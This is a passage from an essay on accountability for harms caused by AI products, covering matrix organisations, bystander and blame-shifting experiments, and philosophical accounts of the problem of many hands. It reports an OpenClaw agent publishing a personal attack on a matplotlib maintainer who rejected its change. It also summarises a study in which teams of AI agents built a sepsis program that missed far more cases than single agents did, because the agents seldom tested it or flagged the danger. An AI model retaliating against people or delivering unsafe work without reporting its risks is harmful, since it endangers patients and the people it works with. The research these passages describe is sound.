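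The critics' strongest evidence comes from the survey. Sixty per cent of employees outside a matrix strongly agreed that they knew what was expected of them at work, while fewer than half of the supermatrixed employees did. People in all the matrix groups were also more likely to say that they spent their days in internal meetings and answering colleagues' requests, which fits the complaint that matrix structures are slow.

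Yet Gallup classed 34 per cent of the supermatrixed employees as engaged, meaning involved in and enthusiastic about their work, compared with 28 per cent of those outside a matrix. The supermatrixed were also about twice as likely as the slightly matrixed to say that their organization helped them collaborate well and serve customers well. The difference in engagement is small, and the matrix may not have caused it, since a company may put its keenest people on the most teams.

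Bazigos and Harter connect clear roles to success through McKinsey's index of organizational health, using answers from more than 780,000 people at 254 companies. Companies that scored high on accountability had a 76 per cent chance of being in the top quarter for overall health, more than three times the expected rate. But accountability is one of the nine outcomes that make up the health score, so companies that did well on it were bound to do better overall. A more persuasive result is that clear roles were one of only four management practices, out of 37, that directly affected the overall score.

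"Accountability" in this research means something close to good internal order, where staff know their duties and whom they report to. Bovens's definition requires someone entitled to question the staff and judge what they did. Either condition can be met without the other. A trainer who let a chatbot flirt with a child under Meta's chatbot standards may have known exactly what the company expected. Conversely, an engineer with two bosses may be confused about this week's priorities even though the company has a full record of who approved every change.

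McCormack and colleagues asked people in the industry who they thought was responsible for AI. The interviewees' answers differed, partly by job. Those in marketing or business development tended to place accountability with outside providers or the compliance department, while those in cyber security and data analysis talked more about weaknesses in the system. Some were certain that the provider of an AI system was responsible for all of it, and others thought so many parties had built its parts that it was no longer clear who was responsible.

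Some of the interviewees' organizations had tried to connect their isolated departments by setting up cross-departmental AI steering committees. This makes the usual claim that matrix structures blur accountability look a bit odd, since these organizations had blurred responsibility without much of a matrix and were adding ties between departments to fix it.

To test directly whether matrix structures blur accountability, a researcher would need to collect cases of harmful products from firms with different structures and check whether a board or regulator could find out who had made the decision in each. None of these studies attempted that. It would be hard to do because companies seldom let outsiders see records of who decided what except under legal pressure, and the cases that reach court are not a random sample.

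### Accountable for more than one controls

The project managers whom Katz and Allen studied had ultimate responsibility for results, yet in most projects someone else had more say over their engineers' pay. Robert Simons, a professor at Harvard University, called this kind of mismatch the "entrepreneurial gap". A manager's span of control is the people, money and other resources the manager can direct, and the span of accountability is the results on which superiors judge the manager. The traditional advice in accounting is to match the two, because it seems unfair to judge people on things they can't affect. In a field study published in 2010, Simons found that firms did so in only a few tasks and functions, and that in most situations managers answered for more than they controlled.

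Simons thought that firms often deliberately hold managers accountable for more than they control. Managers who answer for more than one department can deliver have to persuade colleagues, borrow staff or find a new way to do the job, while those with enough resources to meet every target can carry on as before. *Broader Reach, More Innovation*, in strategy+business, describes this as a way for executives to promote innovative thinking. The gap between accountability and control may be especially useful in a matrix, where it gives people a reason to work across departments.

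Simons and Dávila (2021), in *How Top Managers Use the Entrepreneurial Gap to Drive Strategic Change*, followed the German multinational Henkel from 2008 to 2013. After declaring a new strategy, its senior managers deliberately mismatched people's accountability and control to stimulate individual initiative. This is good evidence that leaders create such mismatches intentionally, but weaker evidence that other firms would benefit from them, because the study covers one company during a change of strategy.

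Elided Branches (2015), an engineering blog, argues that when managers compete for scarce resources and their superiors grade them on different outcomes, the result is "politics and power plays", and the best political player beats the best idea more often than not. This is one practitioner's view, but large AI companies probably fit the description. Their research and product teams need the same scarce computing power, and their bosses judge them on different things.

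Simons was interested in innovation and strategy, but harm to outsiders raises a different problem. Suppose three managers each answer for a chatbot's safety and none of them fully controls it. If it causes harm, the board has three people to question, so accountability is not missing. However, none of the three may have been able to prevent the harm alone, and each can blame the other two.

A gap between what managers answer for and what they control is easier to defend for growth than for safety. A sales manager who can't persuade colleagues misses a target, but if a safety manager can't persuade them, the launch goes ahead anyway, which is roughly what seems to have happened to OpenAI's Model Behavior group. The person who must answer for safety therefore probably needs some power to stop a launch.

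### Can accountability for AI be unachievable?

In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) make the more drastic claim that some arrangements of people, institutions and AI systems make accountability unachievable however hard anyone tries. They reviewed 15 papers and reanalysed 27 interviews they had conducted for a broader project on AI accountability. Thirteen of the interviewees had technical jobs, seven were legal experts, and seven worked on the social side of the technology. They grouped their findings into 20 conditions that undermine accountability, from unclear laws to the pressure for profit.

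Their argument depends on accountability being a status, like being a company director. Expertise alone doesn't make someone a director. An institution has to give them the role, and it chooses people it expects to be able to perform it. Similarly, if nobody in an arrangement can justify their conduct, submit to judgement and face consequences, nobody in it can be accountable.

The argument is strongest for AI systems. Nobody can sue or jail a program, and one interviewee said there is little point in punishing a machine that nobody can rehabilitate. A company that blames a harm on its model is blaming something that can't be held accountable.

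The argument is much weaker for a company with many departments. Nguyen and colleagues list the sharing of responsibility among teams and ranks within one organization as one of the 20 conditions. It came up often, in 25 passages from the literature and 23 from the interviews, though they warn that these counts don't show how common the problem is. They also place this condition at the easy end of their scale. They think a company may be able to deal with it by allocating responsibility clearly and tracking decisions, without new laws or institutions.

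There is some tension between their headline and their details. They hold that no effort can achieve accountability while the arrangement persists. But a company that allocates responsibility clearly has changed the arrangement, so for the problem of many departments, "unachievable" means roughly "unachievable until someone reorganizes". That is much weaker than impossibility, though still worth saying, because it implies that urging everyone to take more responsibility won't help much.

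In another of their conditions, nominal responsibility, a person is responsible on paper but lacks the authority to intervene. This is the bad extreme of Simons's gap. It appeared in only three passages from the literature and three from the interviews, perhaps because people seldom describe their own jobs that way. A company could create this problem while trying to solve the other one if it named an owner for a model's safety but gave that person no say over the launch.

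Nguyen and colleagues checked OpenClaw, a free AI agent that runs on people's own computers, against their list and found 17 of the 20 conditions. One OpenClaw agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected it, the agent published a personal attack on him, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it. OpenClaw has hundreds of contributors, no designated owner and a licence that disclaims liability, so it is close to a worst case, and the researchers acknowledge that choosing it may partly explain the high count. When a model from a company such as OpenAI or Meta causes harm, the public at least knows which company to ask.

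Two points from the interviews do carry over to such companies. First, an AI engineer said that programmers can often trace a fault in ordinary software to a particular line of code, but that it is much harder to trace a fault in an AI system to one person's work. A company could therefore have a clear organization chart and still not know which team's decision made its model flatter people. Second, commercial pressure came up in 20 interview passages. Nguyen and colleagues stress that some organizations benefit from unclear accountability, as a company facing lawsuits might. The studies of research teams leave out this possibility and treat confusion as a defect that everyone wants to fix.

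David Widder and Dawn Nafus studied a related habit among AI engineers in 2023. Engineers build much AI software from modules, ready-made components that other people wrote and that still others will build on. Widder and Nafus found that engineers often regarded harm further down the chain as outside their job or beyond their power, and thought someone else in the chain should deal with it. One engineer interviewed by Nguyen and colleagues compared the same excuse, that the faulty part was someone else's component, to Boeing blaming a supplier.

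Engineers' habit of treating the rest of a system as somebody else's business is understandable, because modules let people work on one part without understanding the others. Working on a module is also different from having two bosses. A matrix, at least when it works, makes specialists deal regularly with someone who cares about the finished product, so it might weaken the habit. Interviews can record engineers disowning a harm, but they can't establish that the engineers took less care as a result or were wrong to disown it. Psychologists have used experiments on shared decisions to test whether disowning a harm makes people less careful.

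## Do people take less care when a decision is shared?

People usually do less about a problem when they think others share it. But a group can still do better than one person, because more people might act. Whether five departments review an AI model more safely than one careful reviewer depends on how much less care each department takes, and on whether one objection is enough to stop the release.

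Sharing a decision can make people less careful in several ways. A reviewer may feel less responsible because other units are also checking the model, or may think objecting is pointless because the company will release it anyway. A manager may pass an unpleasant decision to someone else, who then takes most of the blame. Researchers have tested all three effects, mostly on students, using staged emergencies or small sums of money.

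### Leaving it to others

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, put students alone in small rooms to discuss personal problems over an intercom. The other voices were recordings. In one, the speaker mentioned being prone to seizures and later seemed to have one. The student could hear the seizure but could not tell what the other listeners were doing. The researchers timed how long the student took to leave the room and report it.

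Among students who thought they were the only listener, 85 per cent reported the seizure before the victim's microphone cut out. Among those who thought there was one other listener, 62 per cent did so, and among those who thought there were four others, 31 per cent did. Only 13 students were in each of the first and last conditions, but the differences were too large to attribute easily to chance.

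Darley and Latané explained the result by diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each person to feel less responsible and do less when others share the task. Blame for doing nothing is also shared, and each listener can assume that someone else has already gone for help. The students who stayed in their rooms were still concerned about the victim. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. They also said that the other listeners had not affected their behaviour, but the results contradict this. A company's reviewers may therefore sincerely say that sharing a decision did not make them less careful, even when it did.

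The finding has held up well. *Bystander Effect*, an open textbook chapter by Barleben and O'Mahony, reports that by 1981 people who were alone had helped more than people in company in 48 of 56 comparisons. About 75 per cent of those alone helped, against fewer than 53 per cent of those with others. *The Bystander-Effect*, a meta-analysis of research up to 2010 with more than 7,700 participants, found a modest average effect of about a third of a standard deviation. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies, but this offers little reassurance about reviewers reading test scores, who seldom see any danger.

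Victims, however, care whether anyone helps at all. *Revisiting the issue of safety in numbers* (Stalder, 2008) corrected a small arithmetical error in the 1981 review and found that groups whose members could not see each other were more likely to produce a helper (89 per cent) than one person alone (82 per cent). Groups whose members could see or talk to each other were no more likely to produce a helper as they grew, perhaps because people took others' inaction as a sign that nothing was wrong. Departments that see others' approvals before giving their own may be more like the groups whose members could see each other.

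Evidence from real emergencies looks more encouraging than evidence from the laboratory. *Would I be Helped?*, by Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, analysed security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9 per cent of them, and intervention was more likely when more bystanders were present. But a flaw in a model may be harder to notice than a street fight, because people may not see it unless they look for it.

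The closest evidence from a technology company comes from Meta, where programmers can ask a whole team to review a code change, and each member may then assume that someone else will do it. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) reports that this problem largely disappeared when software instead picked one person at random from its top three recommendations. Other reviews did not take significantly longer or shorter, though one developer had worried that the chosen people would neglect them. Reviewing a code change is a much smaller job than judging whether a model will harm a distressed user, so the result may not carry over fully.

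### Five reviewers and one flaw

Suppose five units review a release, and each would catch a certain flaw half the time if it were the only reviewer. If they work independently and as carefully as they would alone, all five miss the flaw about 3 per cent of the time (0.5⁵), so at least one catches it about 97 per cent of the time. In general, if each unit catches the flaw with probability p, the chance that at least one of the five catches it is 1 − (1 − p)⁵. Darley and Latané used the same formula for groups of bystanders.

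If each of the five units relaxes because four others are checking, and catches the flaw only 10 per cent of the time, together they would catch it about 41 per cent of the time. That is worse than one careful reviewer, who would catch it about 50 per cent of the time. To match that reviewer, each unit would have to catch the flaw about 13 per cent of the time.

A fall from 50 per cent to 10 is steeper than the evidence suggests. In the seizure experiment, the reporting rate fell from 85 per cent to 31. By the same formula, five listeners who each reported 31 per cent of the time would produce at least one report about 84 per cent of the time, almost as often as one listener alone. If each reviewer's chance of catching the flaw fell in the same proportion, from 50 per cent to about 18, five reviewers would still catch it 63 per cent of the time.

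But these figures are optimistic, because they assume that the units' mistakes are independent. Departments often rely on the same tests and summary of results. If 40 per cent of flaws are of a kind that no unit looks for, as sycophancy was in OpenAI's formal tests of GPT-4o, the units together can catch at most 60 per cent, however careful they are.

| Share of flaws each unit catches | Five units with independent mistakes | Five units that all miss the same 40 per cent of flaws |
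|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 60% |
| 18% | 63% | 50% |
| 13% | 50% | 42% |
| 10% | 41% | 36% |

If the five reviewers share this blind spot and relax as much as Darley and Latané's students did, having five of them gives no advantage. The calculation also assumes that a single warning stops the release. If managers on the product line can overrule the warning, as seems to have happened with GPT-4o, the company may catch the flaw and release the model anyway.

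### Expecting it to happen anyway

Economists call a person pivotal if their choice decides the outcome. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested whether people behave worse when they doubt that they are pivotal. Their 252 participants, mostly students, watched a video of mice dying in gas, then chose between taking €10 and saving a healthy mouse. Laboratories had no use for these mice and would have gassed them all, so the experiment saved some, but the participants learned this only afterwards.

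In an experiment by Falk and colleagues, 46 per cent of people deciding alone took money in exchange for one mouse's death. Others decided in groups of eight, without knowing what the rest had chosen, and all eight mice died if even one member took the money. In these groups 58.6 per cent took it, and every mouse in every group died. The difference only just reached statistical significance. The researchers found a larger difference when they replaced the mice with a donation to a charity for children with cancer: 39.7 per cent of people deciding alone kept the money, against 58.3 per cent in groups. When the groups decided again, their share rose by another 12.5 percentage points, while the share among people deciding alone barely changed.

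Suppose the €10 is worth 1 to someone, and the guilt or regret they would feel if the mice died is c on the same scale. Deciding alone, they refuse the money if c is more than 1. In a group of eight, refusing saves the mice only if the other seven refuse too. If they think the chance of that is p, refusing makes sense only if p × c is more than 1. If they think the chance is 10 per cent, they would have to mind the deaths more than ten times as much as they want the money.

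Participants who thought they were unlikely to be pivotal took the money more often. They stated these beliefs after choosing, so some may have been making excuses. Falk and colleagues therefore asked 87 people who had no choice to make, whose estimates for the charity version were about the same on average. If anything, participants overestimated their influence, since nobody in the simultaneous groups was pivotal. About 18 per cent of those who were certain that refusing would change nothing refused anyway.

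Andrew Fastow, the finance chief of Enron who went to prison for hiding its losses, later said that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO". He added that this didn't excuse him.

In the mouse experiment, any one person could cause the harm and nobody could prevent it alone. A department is in much the same position if it expects the company to override its objection. Meta's staff may have felt this way when the leaders of the generative AI group refused parental controls and cited Zuckerberg's decision. If every unit can block a decision, the excuse that objecting is futile mostly disappears, because a single refusal stops it even when all the others have approved. A reviewer may still take less care, however, by assuming that another unit will find the flaw.

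### Passing the decision on

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) had students in Zurich play a game in groups of four. One player could give everyone 5 points, or give 9 each to themselves and a partner and only 1 each to the other two. In some versions, that player could also pass the choice to the partner, who gained just as much from the unfair split. One of the two players who stood to lose could then sometimes give up one point to take away up to seven points from the other players.

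Players who chose the unfair split themselves lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment. If they passed the choice on and the partner chose the unfair split, they lost only 1.31, and the partner lost 3.96. The players seem to have expected this, since 17 per cent passed the choice on when nobody could punish them, compared with 56 per cent when somebody could. In a version with ten rounds, the players who got less under the unfair split kept sparing those who delegated, and delegation became more common over time.

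Delegation mainly shifted the blame, and there is less evidence that it made the outcome worse. When punishment was possible, the unfair split occurred in 39 per cent of groups that could delegate and 38 per cent of groups that could not. Without punishment, the figures were 80 and 65 per cent, but each version had only about 35 groups, so that gap could be chance.

Blame is also harder to shift in some circumstances. Players who left the choice to a computerized die lost 2.98 points when it picked the unfair split, much more than those who passed the choice to a person. Garofalo and Rott, in *Shifting Blame?*, found that when there was room to shift blame and a spokesperson announced an unfair decision, the recipients punished both the spokesperson and the decision-maker more. This may matter to a company that leaves all explanations to its press office.

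The losers in Bartling and Fischbacher's game knew who had chosen what. People harmed by a chatbot seldom know that, and may blame the whole company or its most famous executive. The player who delegated also gave up control of the decision, whereas an executive who asks a committee for advice and keeps the last word does not. If outsiders mistake that advice for delegation, the executive may escape blame despite having made the decision.

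### Having to justify a decision

Making people explain their part in a decision is a less reliable remedy than one might expect. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research and asked when having to justify a judgement reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. In a later interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement, and that only "quite specialized, carefully crafted forms" make people more self-critical.

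Accountability helps only if people know before they decide that they will have to explain themselves, respect the audience but don't know its views, and feel no pressure to defend something they have already said or done. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger argued in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (1989) that people who know the audience's views can simply say what will be acceptable, which takes little effort. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers gave a similar warning about spy agencies in the National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011), calling accountability "no panacea".

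A typical release review probably meets few of these conditions. Reviewers know that the product line wants to launch, and if they approved the last version, they have a past decision to defend. Signing a form for an executive who is impatient to launch may therefore produce agreement more than care. Reviewers have more reason to look for problems if they know from the start that they must explain their findings to someone whose preferences they don't know. An outside regulator might fill that role, at least until the company learns the regulator's preferences.

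Accountability can still help. In Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, players chose the fair split much more often when somebody could punish them. Fear of punishment may be enough when people already know the right thing to do, as those players did, but judging whether a model is safe also requires good reasoning.

### Teams of AI agents

AI companies now give much of their own work to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams in which one agent managed eight others that wrote code. All the agents ran on Anthropic's models, and two of the researchers work at Anthropic.

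In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Meeting both goals was impossible, so the agents had to favour one. With the three models that showed the largest gaps, the share of sepsis cases caught was 35 to 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for a single agent's. With two older or smaller models, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

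Srinivasan and colleagues used another model to read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, whether any had noticed that it endangered patients, and whether any had tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often than single agents. Statistically, the three behaviours accounted for 84 per cent of the safety gain from using a single agent instead of a team.

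This resembles diffusion of responsibility, but part of it may be division of labour. An agent told to write one module has no particular reason to test the whole program, and Srinivasan and colleagues accept that staying within its task can be sensible. Human departments do the same when each tests only its own change to a model. The three behaviours were also a weaker explanation in a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, where they consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

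Several obvious remedies did not work reliably, including a group chat, having the agents review each other's work, and telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety. The last result is the most troubling for companies that say safety is everyone's job. Naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any file, helped more, though unevenly. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written statement of the safety requirements from the manager. The written statement seems to have worked differently from the safety lead, by making the agents more cautious in their own parts without making them test the whole.

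The result also partly held outside programming. When agents wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients, an independent ethics lead raised the ethical score of one model's proposals above the single agent's. Other companies' models may behave differently, and an agent probably obeys a safety lead more readily than a product manager with a deadline would. A company that used such a lead would still need a person to answer for its work.

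## If everyone did a small part, is anyone to blame?

People who share a decision often take less care over it, and carelessness can deserve blame. But harm can also come from work that nobody did badly, or from many small faults, none of which seems to account for it on its own. In those cases, it is unclear whether anyone is morally responsible, even if a court could make the company pay.

### The problem of many hands

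The political theorist Dennis Thompson, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), called this the problem of many hands. Because many officials contribute to a government's decisions, he observed, it is hard to hold any of them responsible for the result. Thompson rejected the two usual answers, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming everyone together. He preferred to judge each person by what they had caused and chosen.

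In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. She also described three other barriers to accountability: treating bugs as nobody's fault, blaming the computer, and letting companies own software without being liable for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, revisited all four barriers for machine learning. The barriers can overlap. If changes by several teams combine to make a model flatter its users, the company can call the flattery a bug, and then nobody asks which teams made the changes.

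In their 2015 book *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart used the term more narrowly. According to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, they meant only cases in which people can reasonably hold a group responsible for an outcome but cannot reasonably hold any member responsible. Others call such a case a responsibility void. The narrower meaning leaves out cases where outsiders merely lack evidence, because in a void even someone with complete records would find nobody to blame. For example, nobody outside OpenAI knows for certain who decided not to alert the police about the Tumbler Ridge killer, but somebody did, and that person may deserve blame.

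Van de Poel and his co-authors also distinguished five meanings of responsibility. Accountability, blameworthiness and liability concern what has already happened. The other two are the duty to bring something about and the virtue of taking on duties willingly. So even if nobody deserves blame for a harm, somebody may still have to explain it or pay for it.

### Four conditions for blame

Most accounts hold a person to blame for an outcome only if, roughly, they contributed to it, knew or should have known that it might happen, could reasonably have acted otherwise, and did something wrong. Philosophers group these conditions differently. Thompson's *Designing Responsibility* (2017) requires that the person's conduct was a cause and that they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Braham and van Hees's *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009) requires that the person chose freely,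 contributed causally, and had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise.

Dividing up the work can prevent any of these conditions from being met. *The Problem of Many Hands*, a TU Delft course page, describes four people connected with a new fire-resistant material. One studies its atomic properties, one uses it to design firefighters' outfits, one runs the fire brigade and hired the designer, and one cleans the outfits. The material turns out to cause cancer under certain conditions. The researcher may not have known that anyone would wear it. The designer may reasonably have relied on the research, and the cleaner had no say in the choice of material. None of the four did anything that looks wrong in itself.

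Wrongdoing is particularly hard to establish because an act can be harmless when one person does it but ruinous when many do. Braham and van Hees discuss herders who share a pasture and together graze it bare. Bringing a cow to a pasture isn't wrong in itself, so it is hard to say at what point any one herder did wrong. A small change that makes a chatbot more agreeable may pose a similar problem.

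### Three teams and four teams

Suppose a model harms people if its score on some scale of bad behaviour rises above 5, and each team's change adds 2. If three teams make changes, the score is 6 and the model causes harm. If any one team had not made its change, the score would have been 4. Each change was therefore necessary for the harm, which is the ordinary test of whether something caused it. But each team sees only its own 2, well below the limit, and nobody adds up the total. All three teams caused the harm, but they may not have known that they were doing so.

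If a fourth team makes a change, the score rises to 8. Without any one of the four changes it would still have been 6, which is enough to cause the harm, so each team can truthfully say that the harm would have happened without its change. By the ordinary test, no team caused the harm, and the fourth team's change clears the first three teams. That can't be right, since the model would have been harmless if nobody had changed it.

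The legal scholar Richard Wright set out a better test in the 1980s, building on earlier work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under this test, which lawyers call the NESS test, an act contributes to a harm if it is a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that together are sufficient for the harm. The changes by teams A, B and C together add 6, which is enough to cause harm whatever team D does. Without A's change, B and C add only 4, which is not enough. A's change is therefore a necessary element of a sufficient set, so A contributed to the harm.

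The same reasoning works for every team. Only a set of three changes is sufficient with every change in it necessary, because 2 × 3 is more than 5 and 2 × 2 is not. The four teams can form four such sets, and each team belongs to three of them. Braham and van Hees give a happier example with the same structure. Three walkers lift a tree trunk off an injured jogger when two could have done it, and nobody would say that none of them helped.

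The test leaves out some people who did very little. If a fifth team's change adds 0.5, no sufficient set needs it, because two large changes plus this one add up to only 4.5, and three large changes are enough without it. But if three teams each add 0.5, all three count, because together with two large changes they bring the score to 5.5, and removing any one would leave it at exactly 5, which is not enough. So whether a trivial part counts can depend on how many other people also played one.

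Braham and van Hees blame a person for contributing to a harm only if the person had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to make them a contributor. In one of their examples, two snipers shoot the same victim at the same moment. Neither could have saved the victim, since the other was going to shoot anyway, but each could have avoided taking part in the killing. Likewise, any of the four teams could have withheld its change, even though the harm would still have happened. So if all four teams knew the total, all four are to blame. But Braham and van Hees assume that people know what everyone can do and what would result, and the teams don't know this.

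In *Being implicated*, Björnsson (2021) argues that blame for a harm depends on whether a person's failure to care enough is part of the harm's normal explanation. He imagines many people pouring paint solvent into a lake after a normally reliable source wrongly told them it was harmless. Adam pours in a little too, knowing it is toxic. The others' solvent alone would have killed the fish many times over. Björnsson thinks it fitting to be indignant with Adam for his recklessness but not for the dead fish.

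Suppose that only team D knew the total. The other three innocently added 6, so the harm would have happened without D. On Björnsson's account, D would be to blame for recklessness but probably not for the harm, while Braham and van Hees would blame D for both. If there were only two innocent teams besides D, D's change would have made the difference, and on both accounts D would be to blame for the harm. The disagreement affects how much D should feel guilty about, but it hardly affects whether anyone should question D, since D was reckless either way.

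### Can it happen that nobody is to blame?

The argument that responsibility voids exist is short:

1. A person is to blame for a harm only if they meet all the conditions for blame.
2. A group can cause a harm even though every member fails at least one of those conditions.
3. So a group can cause a harm for which no member is to blame.

The conclusion follows, and few people would dispute the first premise, so the second matters most. The philosopher Philip Pettit supported the second premise with an example of three workers who must decide whether to give up some pay for a safety device. They vote separately on whether the danger is serious, whether the device would work, and whether the loss of pay is bearable, and they agree to give up the pay if a majority says yes to each question.

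| | Serious danger? | Effective device? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Worker B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Worker C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three workers oppose the sacrifice, yet the procedure approves it. If their families later complain, each worker can say they opposed it. Pettit concluded that the families can blame only the group, which raises the separate question of whether a group can deserve blame.

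Braham and van Hees reply that each worker could have avoided contributing to the decision by voting no on every question. If tactical voting is acceptable, all three are to blame. If morality requires them to vote honestly, they had no acceptable alternative, and none of them is. Braham and van Hees are more reluctant to accept tactical voting when a group has chosen its members for their expertise. The same probably applies to a release review, since a safety tester should not invent a bad result to stop a launch. But the tester can report the true result and still argue against the launch, which Pettit's workers can't do. That makes a case like Pettit's, in which no individual is to blame, less likely in a company whose staff can talk to each other.

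Duijf and Van De Putte (2021) proved in *The problem of no hands* that, when tactical voting is acceptable, a procedure like the workers' cannot produce a void if it is monotonic, meaning that an answer to any one question always pushes the decision in the same direction. Some sensible procedures are not monotonic. In their example, three experts advise on a farm policy that the government should adopt only if it creates no inequality among farmers and if it produces a food surplus exactly when society needs one. A yes vote on the surplus question helps the policy if society needs a surplus and hurts it otherwise. Suppose all three experts expect a surplus and see no need for it, so the government rejects the policy. If the rejection turns out to be a mistake, none of them is to blame, because none had an alternative vote that was clearly better at avoiding it.

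The case of the four teams resembles a monotonic procedure, because every change raises the score and withholding one is always safer. Any responsibility void there must come from ignorance. Real changes to a model may depend on each other. Suppose a new filter works well only with new training data, and either without the other makes the model worse. If neither team can tell whether the other's change will go in, neither has a safer choice, though they could solve this by talking. Duijf and Van De Putte's proof is about votes, so the comparison with model changes is only an analogy.

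In their earlier work on committees, Braham and van Hees thought voids caused by ignorance were too unusual to worry about, because such voids require every member to hold a false but justified belief. In *Voids or Fragmentation* (2018), they conceded that this reassurance is not very convincing outside committees. A company that builds a model in separate stages, each relying on the last, mostly does not work as a committee, so it seems more exposed to voids of this kind than Pettit's workers.

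Braham and van Hees also proved that, unless one person can force whatever outcome they choose, a procedure will sometimes either leave a void, with nobody responsible for some feature of the outcome, or make different people responsible for different features. Suppose a hiring committee ties between three candidates and the chair's vote decides for Ben. One member voted for Alice, who works in the same field as Ben. That member is responsible for the hiring of someone in that field but not for the hiring of a man. Similarly, at an AI company, one team might be responsible for a model's flattering tone and an executive for releasing it despite a warning. An executive who can only accept or refuse a finished model can't force every outcome, because they can't choose what the model is like.

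Braham and van Hees would rather accept divided responsibility than voids, where no one is responsible. That seems right, since dividing responsibility at least gives several people a reason to prevent the harm. But divided responsibility is hard for outsiders to follow, because they must judge how much each person's part mattered, and anyone who wants to avoid blame can dispute their judgment.

### Not knowing and not asking

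The four teams' best defence is that none of them knew the total. *Is Ignorance of Climate Change Culpable?* calls ignorance a plausible excuse for people who did not know and could not have known what would follow. Thompson adds that deliberate or negligent ignorance is no excuse. An executive is still at fault if they should have known that staff were likely to skip procedures, for example because of strong incentives to finish quickly, even if they did not foresee which subordinate would skip which procedure.

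Suppose a team's change adds 2, and the team knows that the limit is 5 and that three other teams are changing the same behaviour. If the other changes are similar, the total will be 8. The team should ask what the others are adding, and if it doesn't, it is to blame for not knowing. If the company never told it about the limit or the other teams, the team's ignorance is much easier to excuse.

But asking would not be enough. If team A learns the total and quietly withdraws its change, the score is still 6 and the model still causes harm, so at least two teams must withdraw. Each team therefore has to ask and then tell the others, or tell someone with the authority to stop the release. With only three teams, one team could have prevented the harm by asking and withdrawing, without telling anybody.

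Some legal scholars doubt that people deserve blame for risks that never crossed their minds. Greenberg notes in *What Does It Say About Me?* that this doubt mostly concerns criminal punishment for negligence, though it sometimes extends to civil liability. It offers some defence to a tired engineer who forgot to ask, but little to a manager who avoided asking so as to be able to deny knowing. Most failures to ask are probably closer to the engineer's, because people who share a task readily assume that somebody else is dealing with it, so blame for them should be mild.

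### Taking part, holding a role and dividing the work

Christopher Kutz, a philosopher of law, argued in *Complicity* (2000) that people are accountable for what a group does if they intentionally take part in it, whether or not their own part made a difference. He discussed the Allied firebombing of Dresden, in which so many aircraft took part that no single crew made much difference, though each crew meant to do its part in the raid.

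Kutz's account is less convincing for the four teams. They meant to build a chatbot together, but none of them expected the harm, and taking part in the work is not obviously the same as taking part in the harm. The account fits better once staff know that a model is harming people and keep working on it as before. OpenAI came closer to that when it returned to a version of GPT-4o that it knew was too flattering.

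Kutz's account could also lead us to blame too many people. Braham and van Hees repeat an old warning that if people share blame merely for belonging to a group, blame falls on everyone indiscriminately. Kutz requires intentional participation, not just membership. But someone who runs payroll at an AI company also intentionally helps it build models, and blaming that person for a chatbot's medical advice seems unfair. Kutz's account therefore needs a way to decide whose participation is too remote for blame.

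A person's job can also make them more to blame than others who did as much to cause the harm. Thompson writes that an oil company executive may have contributed less to a spill than the workers on the rig, but if the executive neglected a duty, others may legitimately cite that failure as one of the most important causes. If it had been somebody's job to add up the four teams' scores, that person would be the obvious one to blame. But this kind of blame can only follow the roles that a company has created, and in the example nobody had that job. Each team's role was to check its own change, and each did.

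Thompson therefore also looks at the people who design an organization. If they had the knowledge and authority to correct a faulty structure and did not, others may rightly hold them responsible for the resulting harm. This account fits the four teams better than Kutz's, because the fault lay in how somebody had divided the work. A manager who let each team test its own change against a separate limit of 5 allowed the total to reach 20. That manager may never have touched the model, but could have prevented the harm by giving the teams one shared limit.

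Thompson admits that the designers may be just as hard to identify. An organization's structure often results from many decisions made over a long time, some by people who have since left. Some people may have noticed the fault but lacked the power to correct it. Thompson thinks those with the power usually should have noticed, but they may not have. He therefore suggests naming people to oversee the structure, so that everyone knows whom to blame next time. He acknowledges the irony of responding to the problem of many hands by adding more people.

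Thompson wants investigators to examine what individuals did, even when many people contributed. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 declined to blame anyone by name, and one of its chairs later said that a list of "bad actors" would have "blown the commission apart". Thompson thought this made its report less useful to future decision-makers. The same criticism would apply to a company that explains a harmful model only by saying what "we" got wrong.

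### Small shares and junior staff

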